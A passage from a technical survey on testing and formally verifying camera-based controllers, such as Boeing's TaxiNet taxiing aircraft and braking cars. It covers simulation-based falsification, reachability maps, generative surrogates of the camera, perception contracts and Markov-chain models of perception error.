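Adding failure pictures to an existing training set worked no better. Enlarging the 82% network's training set by a fifth with ordinary scenes raised its success rate to 85%, but adding the same number of pictures of the crossing instead lowered it to 73%. The researchers say a failure rate of 14% is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

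VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler was good at locating failures, though retraining on the new pictures was less successful at removing them. The sampler runs a batch of scenes, shifts probability towards the ones with the worst results, and repeats. After about 1,200 runs on the first retrained network, it had placed 95% of the probability between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway, the stretch around the crossing.

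### Searching over traffic scenarios

The analyser of Dreossi and colleagues examines single pictures before it simulates any motion. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) skip that step in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. Their tool, Sim-ATAV, varies the set-up of a traffic scenario, simulates the whole vehicle with its perception system, and minimises an objective function that depends on the vehicle's behaviour. Every sample requires a full simulation, but the search takes account of whole sequences of pictures, including those in which a brief misreading does no harm.

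Many choices in a traffic scene are discrete, such as the model or colour of a car, so an optimiser can't move between them in small steps. Tuncali and colleagues handle these choices with a covering array, a short list of tests used in software testing that includes every combination of values for any two (or three, or four) features. Suppose a scene has three yes-or-no features: a dark car, a pedestrian in dark clothes, and fog. There are eight possible scenes, but four tests are enough to include every yes-or-no combination for each pair of features. One test has none of the three features, and the other three have only the dark car and dark clothes, only the dark car and fog, and only the dark clothes and fog.

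That list omits the scene with all three features, and a network might fail only in that scene. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures, but a trained network may not follow the same pattern. They recommend covering arrays only as a supplement to other methods, such as random testing.

They also change what the search aims for. The lowest robustness value may belong to a high-speed crash that no driver could have avoided, for example because a pedestrian stepped out at the last moment. An engineer learns more from a collision at walking pace that slightly better perception or braking would have prevented. Sim-ATAV can therefore minimise the absolute value of ρ, which steers the search towards runs on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Tuncali and colleagues call these "glancing" counterexamples.

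The 2019 version adds models of radar and of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It also lets engineers state requirements for perception alongside those for the whole vehicle. For example, they can require the perception system to classify another road user correctly within one second after that road user becomes visible to the lidar. With both kinds of requirement, the tool can search specifically for sensor failures that lead to a collision. The search can also vary how the other road users move. Tuncali and colleagues demonstrate the tool on three driving scenarios.

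### Mapping every start that leads to failure

The searches so far return individual failures. Chakraborty and Bansal wanted a map of all starting states from which a vision-based controller fails, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube. For the taxiing aircraft, they compute for each state x the robustness value V(x) of the run that starts there, with the 10 m limit. In discrete steps it obeys

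V(x) = min(margin at x, V(x′))

where x′ is the state one step later. If an aircraft has a margin of 2 m now, and the value of its next state is −1, then its own value is −1 and it will leave the runway.

With this rule, there is no need to simulate each run from beginning to end. Chakraborty and Bansal laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over the position across the runway, the position along it and the heading. For each point, the simulator drew one picture, the network processed it, and the controller computed a steering command. The program could then compute V for the whole grid from the stored commands, without drawing any picture twice. The result is an approximation and not a proof, because the calculation doesn't use any pictures from between the grid points.

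The computation took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that separate simulations would have taken 67.5 days, which roughly matches a 6-second run from each of the 1.03 million grid points. They also give the number of points as about 100,000, which would take only a week. The comparison is fair if we want the whole map, but ordinary falsification is quicker for finding a single failure. Random search took an average of 145 runs to find the hardest case they describe, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds each.

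In that case, the aircraft started about 110 m along the runway, to the right of the centreline. The network mistook a painted marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally. It also taxied normally at night without the patch, because the marking was too dark for the network to detect. From 190 m, the aircraft failed at night but not by day, because the network could not detect the centreline in the dark.

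The map also showed that the unsafe area was larger on the right side of the runway than on the left, a weakness that would be easy to miss in a list of separate failures. The camera is on the right wing, so when the aircraft is on the right side of the runway, the camera sees less of the tarmac and the network estimates the position less accurately.

They also mapped the failures of a wheeled robot that navigates an office by camera. The robot's state has five dimensions and the grid has about 24 million points, so the computation took 6.5 days, six of them spent rendering the images and querying the network. The robot tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it, drove at a glass door through which the floor was visible, and ran into one particular wall. When the researchers recoloured that wall to match another, the network chose a sensible route.

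Each map holds for only one environment. A different time of day requires a new set of pictures, and each additional state variable multiplies the size of the grid. Falsification handles many environmental conditions better because it samples a few combinations instead of covering all of them. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes two uses for the failures in a completed map: extra modules can take over when the camera delivers pictures similar to those that caused failures, or engineers can refine the controller beforehand.

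### Falsifiers of 2025 and 2026

Simulation takes most of the computing time in all of these methods, and two falsifiers from 2026 are designed to need fewer runs. In LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a language model chooses the inputs. The program gives the model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of up to ten recent runs. It also includes the moment that determined the robustness value, which for the near miss in the transmission example is the speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds. The model returns ten new numbers, which the program runs in the simulator.

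Naming the inputs and stating the requirement made the search much faster. Given only numbered inputs and robustness values, a small model, gpt-5-nano, needed about 25 simulations to find a violation of the speed limit and failed in one of ten attempts. When it was given the requirement and told that the inputs were throttle and brake, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. The larger gpt-5-mini, used in the main experiments, found a violation on the first simulation in all ten attempts. Random sampling found none in up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

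Of 21 requirements from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14, including two ties. It found no falsifying input for four others. Two of these concern the car's gear, which is a whole number, so the robustness value stays flat over wide ranges of inputs. The model is also slow. In the transmission tests with gpt-5-mini, choosing one input and simulating it took about 82 seconds on average, many times longer than one of Chakraborty and Bansal's taxiing runs.

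Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test the method on perception. Their five systems are the transmission, a neural network controller, a group of cars chasing one another, a collision-avoidance system for the F-16 fighter and a steam condenser. Two of them contain learned controllers, but none is described as having a camera. Scene parameters also have meaningful names, so a language model might well guess that low sun is worth trying, but it would have had little reason to suspect one painted marking 110 m along a particular runway.

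Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, reduce the number of simulations needed by learning equations for the system's motion from earlier runs. Their program computes the input that would make the system violate the requirement most strongly if the equations were exact, then tries that input on the system itself. If the system stays safe, the program relearns the equations with the new run included. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer runs than optimisers that do not model the motion.

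Their tests also used benchmarks from the 2024 ARCH-COMP round, not a camera-based system. With a camera in the loop, the learned equations would have to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as the physics. A mistake confined to one stretch of runway would be easy to miss until a run passed through it.

In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) applied the established tool S-TaLiRo to eight systems, each with a conventional and a learned controller. Here too, the learned component chooses actions rather than interpreting images. The strongest evidence that falsification can handle a perception component therefore still comes from the older studies of braking cars and taxiing aircraft.

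### From a search to a proof

Dreossi and colleagues say their decomposition could also be used to prove a system safe. This would need a verifier that can prove the requirement for the two versions that don't use pictures, and a systematic way to cover the whole region of uncertainty. They left both to future work.

Part of such a proof would not depend on the network. In the worked example, a car that starts 50 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s stops in time using radar alone, whatever the camera reports. The argument assumes that the worst possible classifier is one that is always wrong. This is reasonable for a car approaching a stationary obstacle, because each misclassified image only delays the braking. In other systems, a classifier that alternates between right and wrong labels could cause more harm than one that is always wrong, and the proof would have to account for every such pattern.

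Inside the region, the proof has to account for the network itself, and sampling is not enough. The isolated Inception-v3 error lay among scenes that the network classified correctly, so a network can misclassify a scene even if it classifies the surrounding ones correctly. A verifier would have to bound the network's output for every scene between the samples, which requires a mathematical description of how the scene parameters determine the pixels.

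## Proving the loop with a model in place of the camera

A surrogate provides such a description. It is a mathematical or trained model that stands in for the camera and the scene during analysis. Its inputs are the state and, in many designs, a few latent variables, which vary the image while the state stays fixed. With g for the surrogate and z(k) for the latent variables at step k, the loop becomes

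x(k+1) = D(x(k), C(g(x(k), z(k))))

A box of permitted values for z replaces the environment e, which nobody could list. The claim to prove then covers every image the surrogate can produce rather than every image that can occur.

Akinwande and colleagues treat a state-based controller as a special case of this loop in which the sensor returns the state unchanged. Tools for state-based controllers can therefore be extended to cameras. If g is a network, it has one output per pixel and C has one input per pixel, so an analyst can join them into a single network that maps a few numbers to a command.

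The join also removes the blended images with two faint centrelines, because the convex set is now a range of positions, say from 1 m left of the line to 1 m right of it, and a good surrogate draws a single line for each position. The verifier's bounds still include some images that the surrogate never produces, but this excess shrinks as the range narrows.

The analysis usually lets the latent variables take new values at every step. If z is the height of the sun, the proof has to cover runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. These impossible runs may prevent the analysis from proving a safe system safe. A successful proof is still valid for a steady sun, because it also covers runs with a constant z.

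### Cameras built from geometry

If the scene is simple enough, no trained surrogate is needed, because the rules of perspective determine the image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses these rules for an aircraft that lands by camera. Its scene is the two straight edges of a runway, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. The image is 16 by 16 pixels, each 1 if a runway edge passes through it and 0 if not.

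In a pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance from the middle of the picture that is proportional to X/Z, so halving Z doubles this distance. The division is a problem because most network verifiers work with ReLU networks, which combine weighted sums with the function max(x, 0) and cannot compute X/Z exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the problem by changing coordinates, describing the aircraft's position by the points in the picture where the ends of a runway edge appear. This moves the division from the camera to the equations of motion.

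The network only has to compute which pixels the runway edge crosses. Each side of a pixel is a short segment from A to B. The runway edge crosses this segment if the ends of the runway edge lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the line along the runway edge. The sign of a simple sum shows which side of a line a point is on.

Take the pixel side from (4, 4) to (5, 4) and a runway edge that appears in the picture from (4.2, 2) to (4.8, 9). For the two ends of the runway edge, the sums are −2 and 5. To compare the signs of two numbers a and b, the network computes

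|a + b| − |a| − |b|

which is zero if the signs agree and negative if they differ. (ReLU units can do this because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).) Here the result is 3 − 2 − 5 = −4, so the signs differ. The sums for A and B are 2.6 and −4.4, so their signs differ too, and the pixel is 1.

The positions of the pixels fix all the weights, so the network needs no training. It has 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 for both edges. Santa Cruz and Shoukry connect it to the controller and divide the state space into regions. For each region, they calculate how far the command can differ from the command at the region's centre before the system becomes unsafe, and a network verifier checks that the combined network's command stays within that limit.

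Santa Cruz and Shoukry demonstrated the method on an undemanding property. The aircraft had to avoid one unsafe combination of distance, height and pitch over 20 steps of 0.1 s, but it did not have to land. The scene was also simple, with no colour, clouds, runway markings or noise, and each state produced exactly one image. They acknowledge that a ReLU network may only be able to approximate realistic scenes.

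Computer graphics can describe much richer scenes, in which every object consists of small coloured triangles. A renderer projects the triangles onto the picture and, where several cover the same pixel, shows the nearest. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues extend this procedure from a single camera position to a whole region of positions in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. Their method produces an interval image, which gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value for red, green and blue. Every picture the camera could take from the region lies within those limits.

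Overlapping objects make this difficult. For each triangle, the program computes the colours the triangle could give a pixel and its possible distances. It ignores a triangle at that pixel only if another one is certain to be in front. In an example by Habeeb and colleagues, a red triangle is 10 to 10.5 units away and a green one is at least 20 units away, so the pixel is red.

At another pixel, the red triangle is visible from some positions in the region but not from others, so the pixel could be red, green or the white of the background. The smallest intervals that contain those three colours run from 0 to 255 in all three channels. The interval image therefore allows any colour at that pixel, including blue, which appears nowhere in the scene.

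A network verifier then computes which directions the network could choose for this interval image, from a fixed list such as left, straight and right. The program moves the region in each of those directions and repeats the procedure, producing a tree of regions. If a branch hits an object, the program traces the collision back towards the start, splitting regions along the way, to check whether any actual run leads to it. As a last resort, it divides a region exactly into parts within which the image stays the same.

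That exact division takes too long to use throughout a complex scene, but Habeeb and colleagues use it as a fallback, which lets them prove that their algorithm always ends with a correct verdict of safe or unsafe. Most of the other tools can also end with an inconclusive result. Habeeb and colleagues report that the algorithm works on scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

However, their camera always points in the same direction. The vehicle can slide left or right but can't turn, which rules out the taxiing aircraft, whose heading changes the picture. The triangles also keep their positions and colours, so the scene can't include other traffic or a change in the weather.

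*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* does allow objects to move, by treating the picture as a stack of flat cut-outs. It bounds each cut-out separately, then combines the bounds into one picture. One test case is the Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The first link rotates about a fixed point by an angle θ₁. The second rotates by θ₂ and moves with the end of the first, so it shifts by r cos θ₁ and r sin θ₁, where r is the length of the first link in pixels.

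The bounds on each pixel are linear functions of these rotations and shifts, whereas an interval image has fixed limits. Suppose a link's angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, and a pixel gets brighter as the angle increases. Fixed limits would allow the pixel to be at its brightest even when the link is at 40 degrees, but a linear bound can rule that out. The researchers computed reachable sets several steps ahead for the Acrobot and two other simulated tasks, using colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels.

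Flat cut-outs work for a pendulum seen from the side but not for a car driving past a parked van, because the far side of the van comes into view and no rotation or shift of the earlier picture can produce it. The general definition of a transformation includes changes of brightness and contrast, but the tests used only movement.

All three methods produce either exact images of the scene they describe or bounds guaranteed to contain those images. The paper on geometric transformations points out that learned image generators may not offer this guarantee. But a generator can learn from pictures to imitate skid marks and worn paint, for which nobody has an exact description.

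### A trained generator for the taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues used a trained generator to prove two properties of the taxiing aircraft. They started with a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator takes the position p, the heading error θ and two latent variables, each drawn at random between −1 and 1, and outputs a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and the state (p and θ) and outputs the probability D that the picture is real. Because it also gets the state, it can learn to reject even a perfect picture of the runway if the picture shows the view from the wrong position.

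Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real pictures from generated ones, and the generator to minimise the average of log(1 − D) over its pictures, where D is the discriminator's score. A picture with D = 0.1 contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, and one with D = 0.9 contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. The generator therefore lowers its average by making pictures that the discriminator scores as more likely to be real.

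The aircraft's state does not include its position along the runway, so p and θ don't fully determine the picture. For the same p and θ, the camera may show a painted dash of the centreline or the gap between two dashes. The two latent variables are meant to represent such differences.

The generator only has to produce the 8 by 16 grey pixels that the controller's network receives, not the camera's full colour picture of 200 by 360 pixels. This makes the proof much easier, but it depends on the aircraft steering by a very coarse picture. A network that needed the full picture would require a much larger generator.

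The generator also had to be simplified. Convolutional generators produce good images, but most verification tools required fully connected ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional generator, then trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 256 units to reproduce its images. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the fully connected network has 232,000 parameters, compared with 2.76 million in the original.

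Katz and colleagues also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator. The network appeared to produce only pictures of the gaps between the dashes. This is a common failure called mode collapse, in which a generator produces just a few kinds of picture that fool the discriminator. A proof based on that network would not have covered pictures that contain a dash.

The small generator's 128 outputs are the controller's 128 inputs, so the two can be joined into one network whose four inputs are p, θ and the two latent variables. The generator contributes 1,024 hidden units and the controller only 32, so most of the verifier's work is on the generator, which replaces the camera.

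The first results showed that the generator often produced flawed images near the limits of the latent range. Katz and colleagues therefore simplified the problem further by restricting each latent variable to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the original square. Because these variables have no physical meaning, it is hard to say which views of the runway this restriction removed.

For each cell of the 128 × 128 grid, the verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle φ over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. It uses branch and bound, which bounds φ over the whole box of inputs, splits the box if the bounds are too loose, and repeats until they are within 0.0001 of the true minimum or maximum.

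Suppose the aircraft is 5 m from the line with a heading error of 10 degrees, and the latent variables can put the position estimate anywhere between 4.6 and 5.4 m. If the heading estimate is exact, the steering angle lies between −8.4 and −7.8 degrees, and the proof has to cover that whole range. Together with the limits of the cell, this range gives a rectangle of next states, and every cell the rectangle touches is a possible next cell.

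The first property is that the aircraft does not leave the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline. To prove it, Katz and colleagues work backwards from failure. They set F(c) = 1 for every cell c beyond the edges, and for all other cells compute

F(c) = max F(c′) over all possible next cells c′

A cell gets the value 1 if at least one of its possible next cells has it. Once the values stop changing, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway from every cell with the value 0. These cells cover every position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The runway cells with the value 1 are near the edges, where the aircraft is pointing outwards. The result is inconclusive for these cells, but Katz and colleagues think the aircraft probably has too little time to turn.

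The second property is that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centreline. This analysis runs forwards. It starts with all cells within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of its direction, and repeatedly replaces them with their possible next cells. The region they cover shrinks and stops changing after 16 seconds, when it includes only small heading errors near the centreline. From then on, the aircraft stays in that region.

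The second property doesn't imply the first, because an aircraft can leave the runway briefly and still end up near the centreline. With exact estimates and one steering command a second, an aircraft that starts 9.9 m from the centreline with its nose 10 degrees outwards does this, reaching about 10.3 m before it turns back. Together, the two proofs show that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states and ends up near the centreline, for every sequence of pictures the generator can produce. How well this result applies to the real aircraft depends on how closely those pictures match the camera's.

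### One picture for each state

Latent variables widen the range of commands that a proof has to allow, and the extra width serves no purpose if the generator uses them to draw variation that the camera never shows. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore leave them out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their world model, a trained model that generates what a sensor would observe in an environment, is deterministic, so it produces exactly one picture for each state.

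They also relax what the picture has to get right. The camera affects the rest of the loop only through the controller, so the surrogate ĝ only has to make C(ĝ(x)) close to C(P(x)). In other words, the controller should give nearly the same command for the generated picture as for the real one. Training minimises

L = L_rec + λL_ctrl

where L_rec measures the error in the picture, L_ctrl is the squared difference between the two commands, and λ is 0.1 in the main experiments.

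L_rec gives more weight to the pixels that most affect the controller's command. To find them, the program covers one small patch of a real picture at a time and records how much the command changes. Each pixel's weight depends on the average change over all the patches that include it. A patch of sky that has no effect on braking gets a low weight, so drawing it badly adds little to L_rec.

This weighting could capture failures that a person would overlook. For example, the patch test would give a high weight to the painted marking that Chakraborty and Bansal's network mistook for the centreline, although the marking looks like background. The state would have to include the position along the runway, or the model could not draw the marking in the right place.

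The second term, L_ctrl, is needed because a picture can look accurate and still lead to the wrong command. In MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill, adding this term reduced the average error in the command from 0.25 to 0.02 but made the picture slightly worse. When Geng and colleagues raised the term's weight, λ, far above 1, the pictures deteriorated and the commands hardly improved. Many different pictures lead to the same command, so with too much weight on this term the model, in their words, "fits the given controller rather than the camera".

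Geng and colleagues compared their deterministic model with a GAN that had two latent variables, on a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks. Without latent variables, their model gave bounds on the robustness value that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower from the same starting boxes.

This comparison favours the deterministic design, though, because the state completely determines the picture in all three control tasks, so a latent variable has nothing to represent. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone, which excludes the environment e. Their model and the GAN were also trained differently, so the lack of latent variables may not explain the whole improvement.

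On the taxiway, a model that received only p and θ would have to draw one picture for each pair of values, although the real camera shows several. If a dash is present in half of the training pictures for a given position and heading, the model minimizes the squared error by drawing a half-bright dash, which the camera never shows. Adding the position along the runway to the state would solve this, but it wouldn't help with clouds or low sun. Geng and colleagues say that large variations in lighting may be a problem for their model.

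The training method also ties the surrogate to one controller. Retraining the controller changes both the pixel weights and the target commands, so engineers may need to retrain the surrogate too.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep latent variables but choose what each one represents. Their model for the braking car with a colour camera has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, and the verifier can cover its full range from 0 to 90 degrees. By contrast, the GAN that Cai and colleagues used for the greyscale braking car has four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can say which conditions those values correspond to.

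Training is also simpler when the model's inputs have known meanings. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 pictures in the driving simulator CARLA, with the state and the sun's altitude for each. The model learns to reproduce each picture from those numbers, so it needs neither a discriminator nor random inputs. The loss adds the average pixel error to a measure of how well the structure of the scene is preserved.

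The design separates the shape of the scene from its appearance. The network first turns the state alone into eight channels, each a 32-by-32 grid of numbers. The latent variables then change each channel as a whole:

h′ = (1 + γ(z))h + β(z)

where h is a value in the channel and γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. If γ is −0.4 and β is −0.1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the same rule applies everywhere in that channel. The network combines the channels into a picture and adjusts the picture in the same way. A lower sun can therefore darken the obstacle, but the obstacle's position still comes from the state.

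This design also limits the lighting effects the model can produce. After the two adjustments, each pixel at a fixed state is a quadratic function of the sun's altitude, apart from a final step that squeezes it into the permitted range. That is enough for a scene that gradually brightens, but a poor fit for a sharp shadow that sweeps across the picture as the sun rises. A moving shadow made Boeing's TaxiNet erratic on clear afternoons.

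In return, the model uses only operations that standard verifiers can bound. Both factors in γ(z)h vary, so the verifier encloses their product between linear bounds. For example, if one factor lies between 0.6 and 1 and the other between 0 and 1, the product at the middle of both ranges is 0.4, and the linear bounds there are 0.3 and 0.5. Splitting the ranges tightens the bounds.

Unlike Geng and colleagues, Akinwande and colleagues train their surrogate on the pictures alone and never adjust it to the controller. The same surrogate can therefore serve several designs, and they used it to compare three perception networks for the braking car. However, the training does not single out the pixels that matter to the controller, so a small error in the picture could change the braking command a lot.

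For the taxiing aircraft, Akinwande and colleagues compared only image quality and did not repeat the proof. Their proofs with a world model are for the colour braking car, where they have settled over 80% of the starting cells so far.

The environment in those proofs is still narrow. Akinwande and colleagues describe it as lighting and weather, but only the sun's altitude varies in the colour model. Adding rain or the obstacle's colour would require defining another latent variable and rendering pictures across its whole range. Each addition also gives the verifier another input to bound. A condition that nobody thinks of, such as snow in Wing's argument about specifications, stays outside the proof.

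## Proving the rest of the system under a bound on perception error

A surrogate has to generate images, which a verifier then has to trace through the network. The third response to the problem avoids both steps. The analyst states a bound on the error in the network's estimate, then proves that the controller and the physics keep the system safe under any error within that bound. This proof doesn't require analyzing the network, so the network can be any size.

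The camera and the network together then count as one imperfect sensor, whose output is

y(k) = h(x(k)) + v(k)

where h(x) is the part of the state that the network should report and v is its error. The only thing the proof needs to know about the images is a limit on v.

We can try this on the taxiing aircraft. Suppose every position reading is wrong by at most b metres and every heading reading by at most c degrees, and the errors may change each second in the most harmful way. For small angles the equations of motion are linear, so the aircraft's displacement is a weighted sum of past errors. Nearly all the weights have the same sign, which makes the worst pattern of errors hardly worse than the constant misreadings worked out earlier. Once the effect of the starting position has died away, the aircraft therefore stays within about

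b + 0.6c

metres of the centreline, whatever the pictures look like. With errors of at most 1 m and 5 degrees, that is 4 m, well inside the 8 m limit of one study but outside Boeing's limit of 1.5 m.

The figures of 1 m and 5 degrees come from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, in which Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues count larger errors as misbehaviour. On their 11,108 test images, Boeing's TaxiNet had an average error of 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. Since the average position error exceeded 1 m, some individual errors must have too, so this network breaks the assumption. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't apply to an aircraft that steers by TaxiNet.

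### A bound that grows away from the training data

A single limit on perception error for all states is often unrealistic, because networks do worse in unfamiliar positions. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) lets the limit grow with distance from the training data and designs a controller that keeps the system close to that data.

They assume that the error changes gradually. If the network is wrong by at most R₀ at the training states, then at a distance d from the nearest one it may be wrong by at most R₀ + Sd, where S is the slope. To estimate S, they collect many more pictures from states within a radius r of each training state and take the steepest change in error they observe, Ŝ. The samples may miss the steepest direction, so they add a margin:

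S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ

Here every state within the radius is at most ε from a sample, τ is the smallest distance at which the steepest slope can occur, and L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states. Denser sampling shrinks ε, but the analyst has to assume τ and L. The invented network from earlier, which gets the sign of the position wrong beyond 8 m, has no finite L because its error jumps from 0 to 16 m at the edge of the strip.

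The argument looks circular at this point. The error stays small only if the system stays near its training data, and the system stays near the data only if the error stays small. Dean and colleagues resolve this by writing down both dependencies:

e ≤ R₀ + Sd

d ≤ a + Φe

In these inequalities, e is the largest error during the run, d is now the largest distance from the training data, a is how far the system would stray with perfect perception, and Φ is how far one unit of error can push the state. Substituting the second into the first gives

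e ≤ (R₀ + Sa) / (1 − SΦ)

as long as SΦ is less than 1 and the resulting d is no larger than r. (The printed theorem omits the S in front of a, but the steps of its proof produce it.)

If R₀ = 0.1 m, a = 0.5 m and Φ = 1 (roughly its value for the taxiing aircraft's position), then with a slope of 0.2 the error is at most 0.25 m and the system strays at most 0.75 m from its training data. With a slope of 0.9, these limits rise to 5.5 m and 6 m. If the extra pictures cover a radius of only 1 m, the guarantee is valid only for the slope of 0.2.

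An engineer can repair the second case by lowering Φ, which means using a controller that reacts less to each reading but also follows its intended path less closely. Dean and colleagues show that for some systems this caution is unavoidable, because when the controller violates the condition, some error function with slope S makes the loop unstable.

They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, using dashboard images of 800 by 600 pixels and a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 examples. Over 200 runs, the controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data, while standard designs drifted away until perception failed. The simulated car moved like a point mass that the controller could push in two directions. The theory requires known linear dynamics, and its main version treats the image as a function of the state alone, so it does not cover changing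 weather.

Two papers from the following year kept the same structure. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), the error limit also holds only while the state stays within a given radius, and the design problem constrains the state to stay there. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) derives a limit that holds with high probability for any one fixed picture. This is weaker than a guarantee for a whole run, because a run contains many pictures and the network's earlier errors help determine which ones.

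### Perception contracts

A perception contract states the assumption in a form that doesn't need linear dynamics. It assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted network outputs. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, by Miao, Darir and Mitra, it has to meet two conditions for a set R of safe states:

- Conformance: in every state in R and every permitted environment, the network's actual output lies in M(x).
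- Correctness: if the controller receives any output in M(x), the next state is still in R.

If correctness and conformance both hold and the system starts in R, it never leaves R. Conventional tools can prove correctness because it involves only the controller's code and the physics. Researchers rely on data for conformance, which involves the camera.

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds the sets M(x) from the safety requirement, recorded data, and an analysis of the program that uses the network's output. The safety requirement therefore helps determine how much error the contract can allow. An earlier version, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), applies the method to a car that uses the LaneNet network to keep its lane. The car starts within 1.2 m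 of the lane's centre and within 15 degrees of its direction, and it must stay within 2 m of the centre.

The researchers divide the states into 40, 80 or 160 cells and fit a separate linear formula, with an allowed spread, in each cell. They define a tracking error, which is zero when the car is centred and straight and positive otherwise, and prove that it never increases. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, verified all the resulting abstractions. The data came from six environments, all of them straight roads, with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn.

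In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) automate the construction of the contracts. According to Miao and colleagues, they represent the contracts as decision trees. Astorga and colleagues tried them on an electric vehicle that tracks a lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows, and report that the contracts generalised well to test images collected while the systems ran. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the approach to camera-based automatic landing.

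A contract can also help identify which conditions a system can handle. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) start from a function whose value must keep decreasing as an aircraft approaches its landing path. They use it to find the range of environmental conditions, such as lighting, under which the value still decreases despite the vision system's errors.

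None of these contracts gives a probability of failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a probabilistic guarantee for the abstraction doesn't translate into one for the system. Suppose 99% of test images conform to the contract and a run contains 100 images. Then a run contains, on average, one image that breaks the contract, and the proof doesn't cover the run from that image on. The car may well stay in its lane anyway, but the contract gives no way to calculate how often.

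### Error rates in a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the limit on the error with measured frequencies. They sort the aircraft's position into five classes (centre, two to the left and two to the right) and its heading into three (straight, left and right). Then they count how often TaxiNet assigns each test image to each class:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
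|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Combining this table with a similar one for position, a simple controller and a coarse model of the motion gives a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The program PRISM then computes the probability of reaching an error state. The chain's size doesn't depend on the network or the camera, and a query over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

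The published probabilities are simple enough to follow a few moves by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead should keep going straight. In the model, it does so 61% of the time, turns right 27% of the time and turns left 12% of the time, because of misreadings. After a wrong turn to the right, the controller fails to correct the heading and rolls straight on with probability 20%. If that happens, the same mistake takes the aircraft off the taxiway on the next move with probability 17%. The whole sequence has a probability of

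0.27 × 0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 0.009

or just under 1% within three moves. The mirror-image sequence to the left has a probability of about 0.006%. The difference comes mostly from the table, since TaxiNet recognises a heading to the left almost every time and a heading to the right only half the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect the position of the camera. A limit on the largest error would have hidden this pattern.

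Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the misreadings are independent given the state. But misreadings often share a cause that lasts several seconds, such as a shadow or poor light. If the network misreads the first picture because of a shadow, it will probably misread the next one too, so the true probability of three mistakes in a row is higher than the product.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues deal with one such cause by splitting the same kind of data into bright and dark images. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a chain for each condition, let each scenario last 20 steps and joined two scenarios in a row. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of about 90% or more, the worst-case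 probabilities of an error were:

| Light in the two scenarios | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model samples the lighting again at every step, so the aircraft can go from day to dusk and back within a few steps. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

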